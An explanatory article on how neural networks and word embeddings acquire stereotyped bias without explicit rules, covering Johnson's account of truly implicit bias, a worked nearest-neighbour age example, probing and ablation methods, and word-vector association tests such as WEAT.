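# Stereotyped bias in neural networks that store no stereotype rule

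## What it means for a network to be biased without a rule

Stereotyped bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system describes or treats people that follows a stereotype about their social group. For example, a hiring program may score women lower for technical jobs, or a language model may describe a nurse as a woman by default. A programmer may have written the bias into the system as an instruction, such as "if female, subtract points". The system may instead have acquired the bias from data during training, in which case it may contain no such instruction.

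St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program with written rules to screen applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, completed it in 1979, and by 1982 it did the first screening of every application. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" by name and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and being female took off three on average. Franglen had modelled the program on the human selectors' choices, and it agreed with their gradings 90 to 95 percent of the time. In *A blot on the profession*, an editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) therefore concluded that the program had only copied the selectors' existing prejudice. This bias, too, came from past human behaviour, but Franglen had turned it into rules that worried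 colleagues could find when they reviewed the program a few years later.

Reading through a trained neural network does not reveal whether it is biased. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers set up the training procedure but do not write the behaviour it produces, and that the result is a web of connections too dense for a person to decipher. Even a tiny system can be opaque. A computer scientist writing in Fortune (2023) described a head-tracking program from 1998 that relied on a model of skin colour, a matrix of twelve numbers that a computer had set automatically. Its creator now calls the matrix racist, but says nobody could tell this from the numbers.

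The head tracker also differs from the admissions program in that it draws no conclusion about what anyone is like, so its bias can only concern how well it works for people of different skin colours. Many systems perform worse for some groups without involving any stereotype. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of speech transcription, which makes more mistakes with older speakers and with speakers of African American English. Such gaps can do harm, but they are not stereotyped bias, and finding one does not show whether a network has learned a stereotype.

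### Johnson's claim and its two parts

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) that a program can behave as if it contained a stereotype even though none of its states represents one. She calls such a bias truly implicit. Her example is a toy classifier that judges a new person by the most similar people in its training data. She extends the point to deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers of computing units, and to programs that learn without human-given labels. These systems show harmful biases even though, she writes, they are "less likely" to adopt anything close to an explicit stereotype rule and "unlikely" to use category labels that match the groups named in stereotypes.

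Johnson wrote that this "seems plausible", but she did not examine a deep network or an unsupervised program to check. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) later illustrated the view with another invented program, "MatGPT", which compares applicants for a mathematics degree with past students, most of them men. But what a trained network contains is an empirical question, and researchers have ways to investigate it.

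Johnson claims both that the network contains nothing that amounts to the generalisation "women are bad at mathematics" and that it contains nothing that corresponds to the group "women". The admissions program at St George's had both a rule and a category. A network might have the category without the rule if it distinguished women from men internally but no single part of it linked women to being bad at mathematics. It might also have neither and rely instead on proxies, which are features such as a postcode or a hobby that stand in for the protected attribute. Evidence against one part of Johnson's claim therefore may not refute the other.

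The part about categories is ambiguous. It could mean that the training data had no labels for sex or that the network formed no category for sex, and the first does not establish the second. Jurafsky and Martin report that language models implicitly represent the grammatical structure of sentences, although their basic training consists only of predicting words. If a model can learn grammar without labels for subjects and objects, it might also learn categories for sex or race.

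### How training produces an association

A neural network consists of small computing units. Each takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights, and passes on a single number. The weights determine what the network does, and training sets them.

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. During training, it might receive the words "The professor said that" from a text that continues with "he". The training procedure, called gradient descent, then calculates which small change to each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would have made "he" more probable, and shifts the weights accordingly. It repeats this step over all the training text. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the professors in the text are mostly men, the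 small shifts add up, and the model may come to associate professors with male pronouns, even though the training process includes no instruction about professors or women.

The example involves no human labelling. In supervised learning, by contrast, each training example comes with an answer that the network must learn to give, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or whether an applicant got the job. Unsupervised learning has no such answers, and the training task comes from the data itself. For instance, the network may be trained to predict a hidden word or to match two differently cropped versions of one photograph. Many researchers call this self-supervised learning and treat it as separate from unsupervised learning, but neither uses labels given by humans, which is what matters to Johnson's claim.

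Training without labels removes one source of prejudice, because nobody's judgement of who is competent or suspicious serves as the correct answer. The data still contains information about social groups. Ordinary text is full of pronouns and first names, and photographs show who tends to appear in which surroundings.

### Words and images as points in space

Neural networks work on numbers, so a word or an image must first become a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 1,000 fix a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, which nobody can picture but where the same rules of geometry apply.

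The simplest embeddings are counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show how often certain words occur near one another in Wikipedia. Three of their words and three of the neighbours give this table:

| Word | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

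Each row is a point in three dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. "Digital" and "information" point in nearly the same direction, while "cherry" points elsewhere. Cosine similarity measures this. For two lists *a* and *b*, one multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

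The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, which gives about 442 for "cherry", 2,371 for "digital" and 5,188 for "information". The two comparisons then come out as follows:

- digital and information: (5×5 + 1,683×3,982 + 1,670×3,325) / (2,371 × 5,188) ≈ 0.996
- cherry and information: (442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325) / (442 × 5,188) ≈ 0.018

A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The arrow for "information" is more than twice as long as the arrow for "digital" because its counts are higher, but dividing by length removes this difference and leaves only the angle.

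Training sets a neural network's embeddings, along with its other weights, to whatever values help with the task. The embeddings are not counts, and their individual numbers usually have no obvious meaning, but the distance between two embeddings does. Words that occur in similar contexts end up near each other, so an occupation can end up nearer to men's names than to women's. An image network likewise turns a photograph's pixel values into a list of numbers, and it treats two photographs as similar when their lists are similar.

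A direction is a line in such a space along which some property varies. Jurafsky and Martin describe work in psychology from the 1950s that scored words on how pleasant they are, how strong an emotion they provoke, and how much control they suggest. "Courageous" scores 8.0, 5.5 and 7.4, and "heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. Pleasantness has its own axis here, but in a learned embedding the direction for a property is more often at an angle to the axes, so moving along it changes many of the numbers at once.

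Researchers often look for a direction by subtracting one point from another, but a direction drawn from a single pair of words can easily mix the property of interest with something else. For example, "courageous" minus "heartbreak" gives 5.5, −0.2 and 3.8. The two words differ mainly in pleasantness, but they also differ a good deal in control.

Directions also matter because examining single neurons can be misleading. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying how language models work internally, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons by assigning the features directions nearly at right angles to one another. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things. Someone who searched the neurons one at a time for a "female" neuron might find none, even though the network clearly represents sex along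 a direction that involves many neurons.

### Encoded and used

To find out whether a network represents a property, researchers commonly train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's representations as input. Suppose a network scores job applications and has never received the applicants' sex. An experimenter who knows their sex runs a few thousand applications through the network, records the numbers that one layer produces for each application, and trains the probe to predict sex from those numbers. The experimenter then tests the probe on applications it has not seen. If the probe does much better than chance, the network encodes sex at that layer.

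This would count against the view that the network contains nothing corresponding to the group, but it would not show that sex affects the scores. The information might be a by-product of something else the network picked up, such as writing style, and later layers might not use it. To show that a network uses a property, one has to change the property inside the network and see whether the output changes.

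Ablation is one such intervention. The experimenter switches off part of the network's activity, or replaces it with something uninformative such as its average value, and observes what stops working. OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. In Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. The researchers cut a model down to the few connections that seemed to handle this task. This small circuit was sufficient, because it still chose the right mark when they removed the rest of the model, and necessary, because the model failed when they deleted those connections. The result was unusually clear, partly because OpenAI had forced most of the weights in these models to be zero, and the connections in an ordinary network are far more tangled.

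The course lecture *Interpretability* makes a similar distinction, listing probes under the question of what a model knows and interventions on its activity under the question of how it computes. Both methods can give false negatives. A probe that can draw only straight boundaries will miss a property that the network encodes in a more complicated way. An ablation may leave the output unchanged because the network can reach the same answer another way, such as through a proxy. Neither method, by itself, finds a rule. Even if a network encodes sex and uses it, the link between sex and the score might be spread over thousands of weights, with no identifiable part that contains the stereotype.

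### Alignment training

Language models that people talk to are first trained to predict words, a stage called pretraining. A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Later training, called alignment training, teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

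Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to tens or hundreds of thousands of sample instructions. Some samples show refusals, such as to a request for help obtaining another person's social security number. Next, in preference alignment, people or another language model compare two responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. Developers can use this process to discourage a model from giving openly prejudiced answers.

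Both steps adjust the weights that pretraining set, but they do so using responses to particular prompts. A model that learns to reject the sentence "women are bad at mathematics" has not necessarily lost the association it picked up from trillions of words, and it may still mark down a woman's application when the prompt doesn't mention stereotypes.

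## A nearest-neighbour classifier that judges by age

Johnson's toy classifier predicts whether a person is good or bad with computers. It uses k-nearest neighbours, a method that stores cases with known answers and classifies a new case by the majority among the k most similar ones. In her introductory example, the program stores the lengths and widths of many labelled skis and snowboards. If the five nearest to an unknown board are one ski and four snowboards, the program outputs "snowboard". For people, she uses only one measurement, age.

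Suppose the program has records of eleven people. Those aged 22, 25, 31, 38, 58 and 75 are good with computers, and those aged 45, 64, 68, 71 and 79 are bad with them. With k set to 5, the program classifies a newcomer using the five people closest in age. For a newcomer aged 70, these are the people aged 71, 68, 75, 64 and 79. Four are bad with computers and one is good, so the program outputs "bad". For a newcomer aged 29, the nearest people are 31, 25, 22, 38 and 45. Four are good and one is bad, so the output is "good".

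Repeating the calculation for every age shows that everyone up to 49 gets "good" and everyone from 50 upwards gets "bad". The single line of code "if age is 50 or over, answer bad" would produce the same answers. But the number 50 appears neither in the classifier's code, which only calculates distances and counts votes, nor in the records. The switch comes at 49.5 because that is halfway between 31 and 68. Below that point, the skilled 31-year-old is among the five nearest neighbours. Above it, the unskilled 68-year-old replaces the 31-year-old and changes the majority to "bad".

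Now add three people who are good with computers, aged 69, 70 and 72. The neighbours of the 70-year-old newcomer change as follows:

| Neighbour | Original records | With three people added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71, bad | 70, good |
| 2 | 68, bad | 69, good |
| 3 | 75, good | 71, bad |
| 4 | 64, bad | 72, good |
| 5 | 79, bad | 68, bad |
| Output | bad (4 to 1) | good (3 to 2) |

The classifier improved without anyone editing a rule, because it has none. Everyone aged 69 or over now gets "good", but people aged 50 to 57 and 65 to 67 still get "bad".

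The three extra records could correct the data or distort it, depending on why the original records looked as they did. Johnson describes three possibilities. The programmer may have collected the data at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching social media to residents of an assisted living facility, so the sample had too many skilled young people and too many struggling old ones. The person who labelled the records may have wrongly marked older people as bad with computers. Or the sample may be accurate because older people in that society are less skilled on average, perhaps as a result of discrimination. Adding skilled older people would make the records more representative of the population in the library case, but less representative if the sample was already accurate.

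### From the classifier to truly implicit bias

The program treats older people as if it stored the rule "elderly people are bad with computers". Yet nothing in its code refers to the elderly, and each of its records describes one person. Its bias is therefore truly implicit in Johnson's sense.

She argues that the same could be true of people. A man helps his elderly colleague Jan to join a Zoom interview and explains that Jan is elderly and that elderly people are bad with computers. A second colleague also helps Jan but cannot say why, and sincerely reports that older people are as good with computers as anyone else. The second colleague may hold the stereotype as an unconscious belief. Or she may be comparing Jan with older people she has met, much as the classifier does, in which case she has no such belief, even an unconscious one.

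The example shows only that this is possible. The second colleague would behave the same way in either case, so watching her help Jan does not show which is true. Asking her may not show this either. Psychologists have found that people can predict their scores on tests of implicit bias if they attend to their gut feelings. Johnson (2023), in *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias*, replies that this shows awareness of the biased reaction, but not of what causes it. Researchers can, however, examine the inner workings of a computer program.

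She argues against representationalism about bias, the view that to have a bias is to have certain mental states, such as stereotypes or attitudes. The standard psychological theories take this view. In *The Psychology of Bias*, Johnson (2019) distinguishes two kinds. On the first, implicit bias is an automatic association, so that thinking of someone as elderly brings "frail" or "forgetful" to mind. On the second, it is an ordinary belief that happens to be unconscious. On both, the bias is something the person has stored about the group, so neither would account for the second colleague's bias if she only compares Jan with individuals she remembers.

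### Two accounts of what a bias is

Johnson's alternative, the functional account, defines a bias by what it does. Evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, which philosophers call underdetermination, and a bias is whatever systematically leads a system to one conclusion rather than another. In her standard example, a shaded circle on a flat page could be a bump or a hollow, depending on where the light comes from. People see one or the other, depending on the shading, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is usually right, and nobody could see depth without assumptions like it.

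*The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (Johnson, 2024) sets three conditions for social bias. The bias must resolve underdetermination, take as input that someone belongs to a social group, and produce as output that the person has a trait stereotypical of that group. The account leaves open what connects the input to the output. The first colleague connects them through a belief, and the classifier through a set of records and a distance calculation. One person could even have the same bias in both perception and reasoning, so arguing them out of a belief might leave the perceptual bias untouched.

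The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a rival account on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as believing what the evidence supports or treating people with respect. Johnson explains in her survey of the debate that this account fits the fact that calling someone biased is normally a criticism. It also explains why people disagree about who is biased, since they disagree about the norms. But some systematic errors do not seem to be biases, such as Johnson's example of always pronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle". And vision scientists call the assumption about light a bias, although it helps people see correctly.

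On the functional account, the age classifier is biased in the same sense as the program that sorts skis from snowboards, and a further argument must show what is wrong with it. On Kelly's account, the classifier is biased only if it breaks a norm. One possible norm is that a program should not mark down a skilled person because of other people's failings, as this one does to the skilled 75-year-old in its own records. Neither account requires a stored stereotype, so someone who rejects Johnson's definition of bias can still accept that truly implicit biases exist.

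### Whether the program contains the generalisation after all

Anyone who reads the eleven records can see the trend, but the records alone do not amount to a rule that older people are bad with computers. Only the records, the distance calculation and the choice of k together produce that pattern, and a different k gives quite different behaviour. With k set to 1, a newcomer aged 74 gets "good", because the nearest person is the skilled 75-year-old, and a newcomer aged 47 gets "bad". With k set to 11, everyone gets "good" regardless of age, because six of the eleven people are skilled.

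The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a similar case in 1977. A designer of chess programs had criticised a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program had many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Johnson applies the example to people, noting that a chess player may be aware of every move she makes and still be surprised when an opponent complains that she always brings her queen out early.

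Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, replies that we should look at what a program constructs while it runs as well as at its code. The chess program might have a general instruction to make deploying its highest-rated piece a goal. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the program would briefly contain the goal "deploy the queen", and the puzzle would disappear. The same check finds no stereotype rule in the age classifier, because what it constructs while it runs is a list of distances and a count of votes, all about one newcomer.

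Cummins accepts that a system can also carry information that it never represents. He imagines written directions to his house that consist of left and right turns and the position of a parked car. The directions lead to the right address without stating it, but only in the right town. Similarly, the classifier's code disadvantages older people only when combined with records like these. The analogy is imperfect, since the town is outside the directions and the records are inside the program, so an objector could insist that the program as a whole contains the generalisation. But if behaving according to a pattern were enough to represent it, then a rubber band, another of Cummins's examples, would represent the rule that it should stretch when pulled.

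Logistic regression is a harder case for Johnson. This method multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Fitted to the original eleven people, it gives

log-odds of "bad" = 0.0785 × age − 4.46

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "bad" divided by the probability of "good". A positive total means that "bad" is the likelier answer. For a 70-year-old the total is 1.04, a 74 percent probability of being bad with computers. For a 29-year-old it is −2.18, or 10 percent. Each additional ten years multiplies the odds by about 2.2, and the answer switches to "bad" at 57.

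Nobody wrote the number 0.0785, but it is hard to deny that this program contains a rule. Age affects the answer only through that one weight. Setting it to zero would give everyone the same answer, and making it negative would favour older people. The weight works much like the three-point deduction for women in the St George's admissions program, except that it came from data. If the programmer adds the three skilled older people and refits the model, the weight falls to about 0.047 but stays positive, and the cut-off moves to 72.

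Cummins would say that the program executes this rule without representing it, because it cannot reason from the rule or check it against evidence. But he says the same of a chess program whose code contains an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early, so by his standard St George's program did not represent its rule about women either. Johnson instead contrasts truly implicit bias with a rule written in the code. By her standard, the nearest-neighbour program is a clear example of truly implicit bias, and the regression is at best a doubtful one.

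A trained neural network is more like the regression than the nearest-neighbour program. A logistic regression is in effect a single unit of a network, and both keep only weights and no longer need the training examples. The nearest-neighbour program has no rule because its bias comes from comparing people with stored records, so this explanation does not apply to a network, which stores no records. The toy example cannot show whether any part of a network plays the same role as the 0.0785. That depends on the results of tests for representation in trained networks.

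### Deleting age

The classifier also leaves the other part of Johnson's claim untested, because it receives everyone's age even though it has no rule about older people. Johnson argues that deleting age from the records may achieve little, and calls this difficulty the proxy problem. Her example replaces age with how much a person trusts Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65 according to an article she cites. If trust rose by the same amount with each year of age, every distance would change by the same factor, so the same five people would be nearest and every answer would stay the same. A looser correlation would change some answers but could still leave older people more likely to get "bad".

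The same thing can happen without anyone choosing the substitute. A learning program searches for whatever best predicts the answers in its data. If a programmer stops it from using race, and postcodes correlate with both race and the answer, postcodes become the next best predictor. Johnson gives the example of COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It did not receive their race, but its other inputs together correlated with race. ProPublica, a news organisation, found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

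Proxies are also common in harmless reasoning. A program that recognises dogs in photographs has to use patterns of pixels as a proxy for dogs. So correlation alone does not make the use of a feature objectionable, and philosophers disagree about what does.

It is less clear that a program that uses only a proxy is biased about the group. In 2020 Johnson described a third colleague, who ignores Jan's age but concludes from her trust in Fox News that she is bad with computers. Johnson wrote that he has a bias that causes him to treat elderly people that way. In 2023 she was more cautious. She imagined a researcher called Mark who picks papers to read by citation count and never notices who wrote them. If women's papers receive fewer citations, he will tend to pass over women, but Johnson says that he "does not obviously have a bias against women". This fits her condition that a social bias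 takes membership of a social group as its input.

To tell the cases apart, she suggests looking at how someone treats people they mistake for members of the group. Suppose a clerk enters a 29-year-old's age as 70 by mistake. The original classifier then outputs "bad", so it is responding to age as recorded. The version based on Fox News gives the same answer whatever age the clerk enters. This supports the view that the second program has no input for age, but older people may fare just as badly under it. In her 2024 survey, Johnson returns to a broader view, describing an evaluator who considers only standardised test scores and rejects a woman whose score is low. She writes that if unequal access to test preparation explains women's lower scores, one could argue that his method is a form of gender bias even though he deliberately avoids information about gender.

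### The conflict with accuracy

Johnson argues that removing every proxy, so that none can replace another, risks making the program less accurate, because in a society shaped by discrimination the best available predictors often correlate with membership of a disadvantaged group. Her example is a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and relies on publication records. Women make up about 25 percent of philosophy faculty but write only 14 to 16 percent of the published papers, so this apparently neutral criterion disadvantages them. If the department ignores publications, it loses what many would consider a reasonable measure of a candidate's work.

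Tested on its own eleven toy records, the original program is right about eight people and wrong about the unskilled 45-year-old and the skilled 58- and 75-year-olds. Without age or any substitute for it, the program can do no better than answer "good" for everyone, which is right for six people, a loss of two correct answers.

A short practical test of computer skills could avoid this loss. Its results could be correct for all eleven people, including the two skilled older people who now get the wrong answer. Better information can make a classifier both more accurate and fairer to individuals. But even a perfect test would correlate with age, because four of the six people over 50 in these records are bad with computers, compared with one of the five younger people. Removing every feature that correlates with age would therefore also remove skill.

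Johnson also objects to her own dilemma that the measure of accuracy may itself reflect discrimination. Suppose the 64- and 68-year-olds were in fact skilled, and a prejudiced labeller marked them as bad. The age-based program would still match more labels than the program that calls everyone good, eight to six, but it would judge fewer people correctly, six to eight. Removing age would then seem to reduce accuracy when it actually improved it.

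Correcting the labels would solve this problem, but only if people agree on which labels are correct. "Good with computers" could mean quick with social media or careful with spreadsheets, and the choice affects who counts as skilled. Similarly, a department could count contributions to diversity as part of merit when hiring, but Johnson notes that this standard would also rest on moral and political assumptions. She credits an anonymous referee with the point that a forced choice between inclusion and excellence probably relies on too narrow an idea of excellence.

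Johnson therefore concludes that there are "no purely algorithmic solutions" to algorithmic bias. A program can maximise agreement with a set of answers, but it cannot establish that they are the right answers or how much accuracy is worth giving up. Changing the program or its data can still help, since three new records were enough to reverse the answer for the 70-year-old. Another option is to give the program the sensitive attribute itself and use it to offset the effect of the proxies. Johnson is sympathetic to this but leaves the details to later work, and someone would still have to decide how large the correction should be. In her survey, she recommends combining such changes, which are easier but often short-lived, with changes to the social conditions that the data reflects.

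## Word vectors that learn stereotypes from which words occur together

Training spreads an association over many numbers in word vectors, whereas the regression on age holds its rule in a single weight. word2vec, from 2013, and GloVe, from 2014, are programs that use ordinary, unlabeled text to compute a vector for each word, usually a list of 100 to 500 numbers. Researchers call these vectors static because a word has the same vector in every sentence. Language models, which compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, have since replaced them in most applications, but static vectors are simple enough that one can roughly predict their contents from the text.

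### How the text becomes vectors

The best understood version of word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling. The program moves through the text and pairs each word with its neighbours. If neighbours are words up to two places away, it pairs "engineer" with "the", "said" and "he" in the sentence "The engineer said he was late". Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the central word (*w*) and one for when it is a neighbour (*c*).

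The program learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. For each real pair in the text, it draws *k* random words from the text as fake neighbours. It then calculates each pair's dot product *w*·*c*, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the result into a probability that the pair is real. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to raise this probability for the real pair and lower it for the fakes.

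Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process settles. Suppose the text yields *D* pairs in total. A word and a neighbour occur as a real pair #(*w*,*c*) times, and the program can expect to draw them as a fake pair *k* × #(*w*) × #(*c*) / *D* times. The real pairs push the dot product *x* up and the fake ones push it down. The two forces balance when

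#(*w*,*c*) × σ(−*x*) = *k* × #(*w*) × #(*c*) / *D* × σ(*x*)

Because σ(*x*) divided by σ(−*x*) equals e^*x*, taking logarithms gives

*w*·*c* = log[#(*w*,*c*) × *D* / (#(*w*) × #(*c*))] − log *k* = PMI(*w*,*c*) − log *k*

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were scattered independently through the text. It is zero if the two frequencies are equal and positive if the words occur together more often than chance predicts.

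Subtracting the equation for "she" from the equation for "he" removes log *k* and the overall frequency of the word:

*w*·(*c*_he − *c*_she) = PMI(*w*,he) − PMI(*w*,she) = log[p(*w*|he) / p(*w*|she)]

Here p(*w*|he) is the share of all pairs with the neighbour "he" in which *w* is the central word. Take an invented text with a million pairs, in which "engineer" is the central word of 1,000:

| | Neighbour "he" | Neighbour "she" |
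|---|---|---|
| All pairs with this neighbour | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Pairs with "engineer" | 40 | 5 |
| Share with "engineer" | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| PMI | 1.39 | 0 |
| *w*·*c* when *k* is 5 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

"Engineer" occurs eight times as often near "he" as near "she", but "he" is twice as common, so each "he" is four times as likely as each "she" to have "engineer" nearby. The dot products of the vector for "engineer" with those for "he" and "she" differ by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4.

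The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair independently. In practice they have too few, so training fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on Wikipedia with *k* set to 5, the training objective was 36 percent away from its best possible value with 500 dimensions and 7 percent away with 1,000.

GloVe first counts how often each word occurs near each other word, giving a count *X* for each pair. It then fits vectors, and one constant for each word and each neighbour, so that the dot product *w*·*c* plus the constants is as close as possible to log *X*. Errors on common pairs count for more. With the usual settings, a pair with a count of 1 has about 3 percent of the weight of a pair with a count of 100 or more. If the constants account for how common each word is, the dot product again approximates PMI.

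### Where the association is stored

A table of counts would have one cell for how often "engineer" appears near "he", and anyone could look it up or change it. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full table would have about 36 billion cells. Two sets of 500-dimensional vectors for those words contain about 190 million numbers, so each number has to be used to represent many word pairs.

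The association between "engineer" and "he" is a relation between vectors, and no single entry stores it. Suppose there are only two dimensions, the vector for "engineer" is (1, 0.6), and *c*_he − *c*_she is (0.9, 0.81). The dot product is 0.9 + 0.486, or about 1.39. If we rotate the whole space by 90 degrees, the vectors become (−0.6, 1) and (−0.81, 0.9). Every entry has changed, but the dot product is still about 1.39. The training objective depends only on dot products, so it has the same value for both versions.

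This fits the part of Johnson's claim about rules better than the part about categories. The program handles "he", "she" and "woman" like any other words in its vocabulary, but their vectors give it something that corresponds to gender.

Recent theory explains why gender becomes a direction in the space. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Karkada and colleagues that models such as word2vec learn the strongest overall patterns in a table close to the PMI table. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues propose that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. PMI is a logarithm, so these effects add up. Each attribute then contributes its own direction,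 and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

In this theory, the gender direction comes from the whole vocabulary. It remains even if one deletes the co-occurrences of the pairs that illustrate it, such as "king" with "queen", which matches what earlier researchers had observed in real text. "Engineer" is not masculine by definition, so it does not fit neatly into a scheme of yes-or-no attributes, but it will still lie towards the masculine end if it shares enough neighbours with masculine words. Researchers who found such a direction then tried to remove it.

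### A test for people and its copy for vectors

To measure associations like these, researchers borrowed the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology, in which people use two keys to sort items into categories as fast as they can. In one round of the race version, "White" and "good" share one key, while "Black" and "bad" share the other. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Faster responses in the first round count as an association of White people with good. The score is the difference in response times between the rounds divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the times vary.

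*The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, a review favourable to the test, reports results from 3.3 million Americans between 2007 and 2020. Sixty-five percent showed a meaningful association of White with good, but only 29 percent said they preferred White people. The review does not address whether the association or something more like a belief produces the response. The test therefore does not establish whether a person like Johnson's second colleague holds an unconscious stereotype.

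In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced response times with cosine similarities. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as science and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as male and female words. The association of one target word *w* is

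*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

and the effect size is

*d* = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all target words)

For example, suppose two science words have associations of 0.06 and 0.04, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.04. The averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.041, so *d* is 1.94, close to its maximum of 2. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test divides the target words into two sets in every possible way and calculates how often the difference is larger.

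Caliskan and colleagues did not train any vectors themselves. They downloaded GloVe vectors that its creators had trained on 840 billion words and other tokens from the web, so that the results would apply to software already in use. They took their word lists from published IATs. The table gives six of their ten comparisons:

| First association tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in vectors |
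|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable because the subjects in the first column are people, from 26 in the race test to about 43,000 in the age test, while those in the second are words, sometimes only eight per set. Caliskan and colleagues found the same pattern in every IAT they tried. They also repeated the tests with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and report significant effects throughout in the study's 2016 preprint.

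Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a hiring experiment in which researchers sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, changing only the names. European American names had brought 50 percent more interview invitations than African American names. In the vectors, the European American names were again closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two different lists. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that people, too, might absorb prejudice just by learning a language, and that researchers should rule this out before looking for more complex explanations. The results show that text contains enough information for this, but not that people learn prejudice from it.

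### A prejudice or a fact about employment

Caliskan and colleagues also calculated how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations leaned towards female words. This had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. One could conclude that these vectors contain no prejudice and only reflect who does which job.

*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* gives some support to this reading. It compares vectors trained on a century of text with census data and reports that changes in the vectors closely follow changes in the population and occupations. But a correlation cannot show whether the vectors exaggerate. If the vectors linked every occupation to its majority sex ten times as strongly, the correlation would still be 0.90. How often text mentions something also doesn't reliably reflect how common it is. *A Bayesian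 approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that people write about heads more often than about kidneys, although kidneys are no rarer.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, tested for exaggeration directly. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia and compared how gendered a word is in the vectors with how gendered it should be according to the log ratio derived above. They averaged over ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". Negative numbers mean that a word leans female:

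| Word | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |

Across 68 stereotyped words, the average strength of the association, ignoring its direction, rose from 0.253 to 0.450. Across 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. The exact values depend on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate, but those estimates would not easily explain why the average rose for stereotyped words and barely changed for neutral ones.

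They attribute the increase to indirect similarity between words. The vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce every count, so training moves words together if they share many neighbours, even if they rarely occur together. "Nurse" may therefore move towards "she" partly because of other words that both occur with. As a result, the vectors don't exactly reflect the text, let alone who works in each job. "Architect", for example, leans slightly female in the text but male in the vectors.

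Employment patterns cannot account for the racial associations, because the pleasantness of a name is not a fact about the labour market. Even an accurate association can lead a program to stereotype people. A program that assumes every nurse is a woman will usually be right, but it will misdescribe every nurse who is a man, much as the age classifier misjudges the skilled 75-year-old.

### Tracing the association to particular documents

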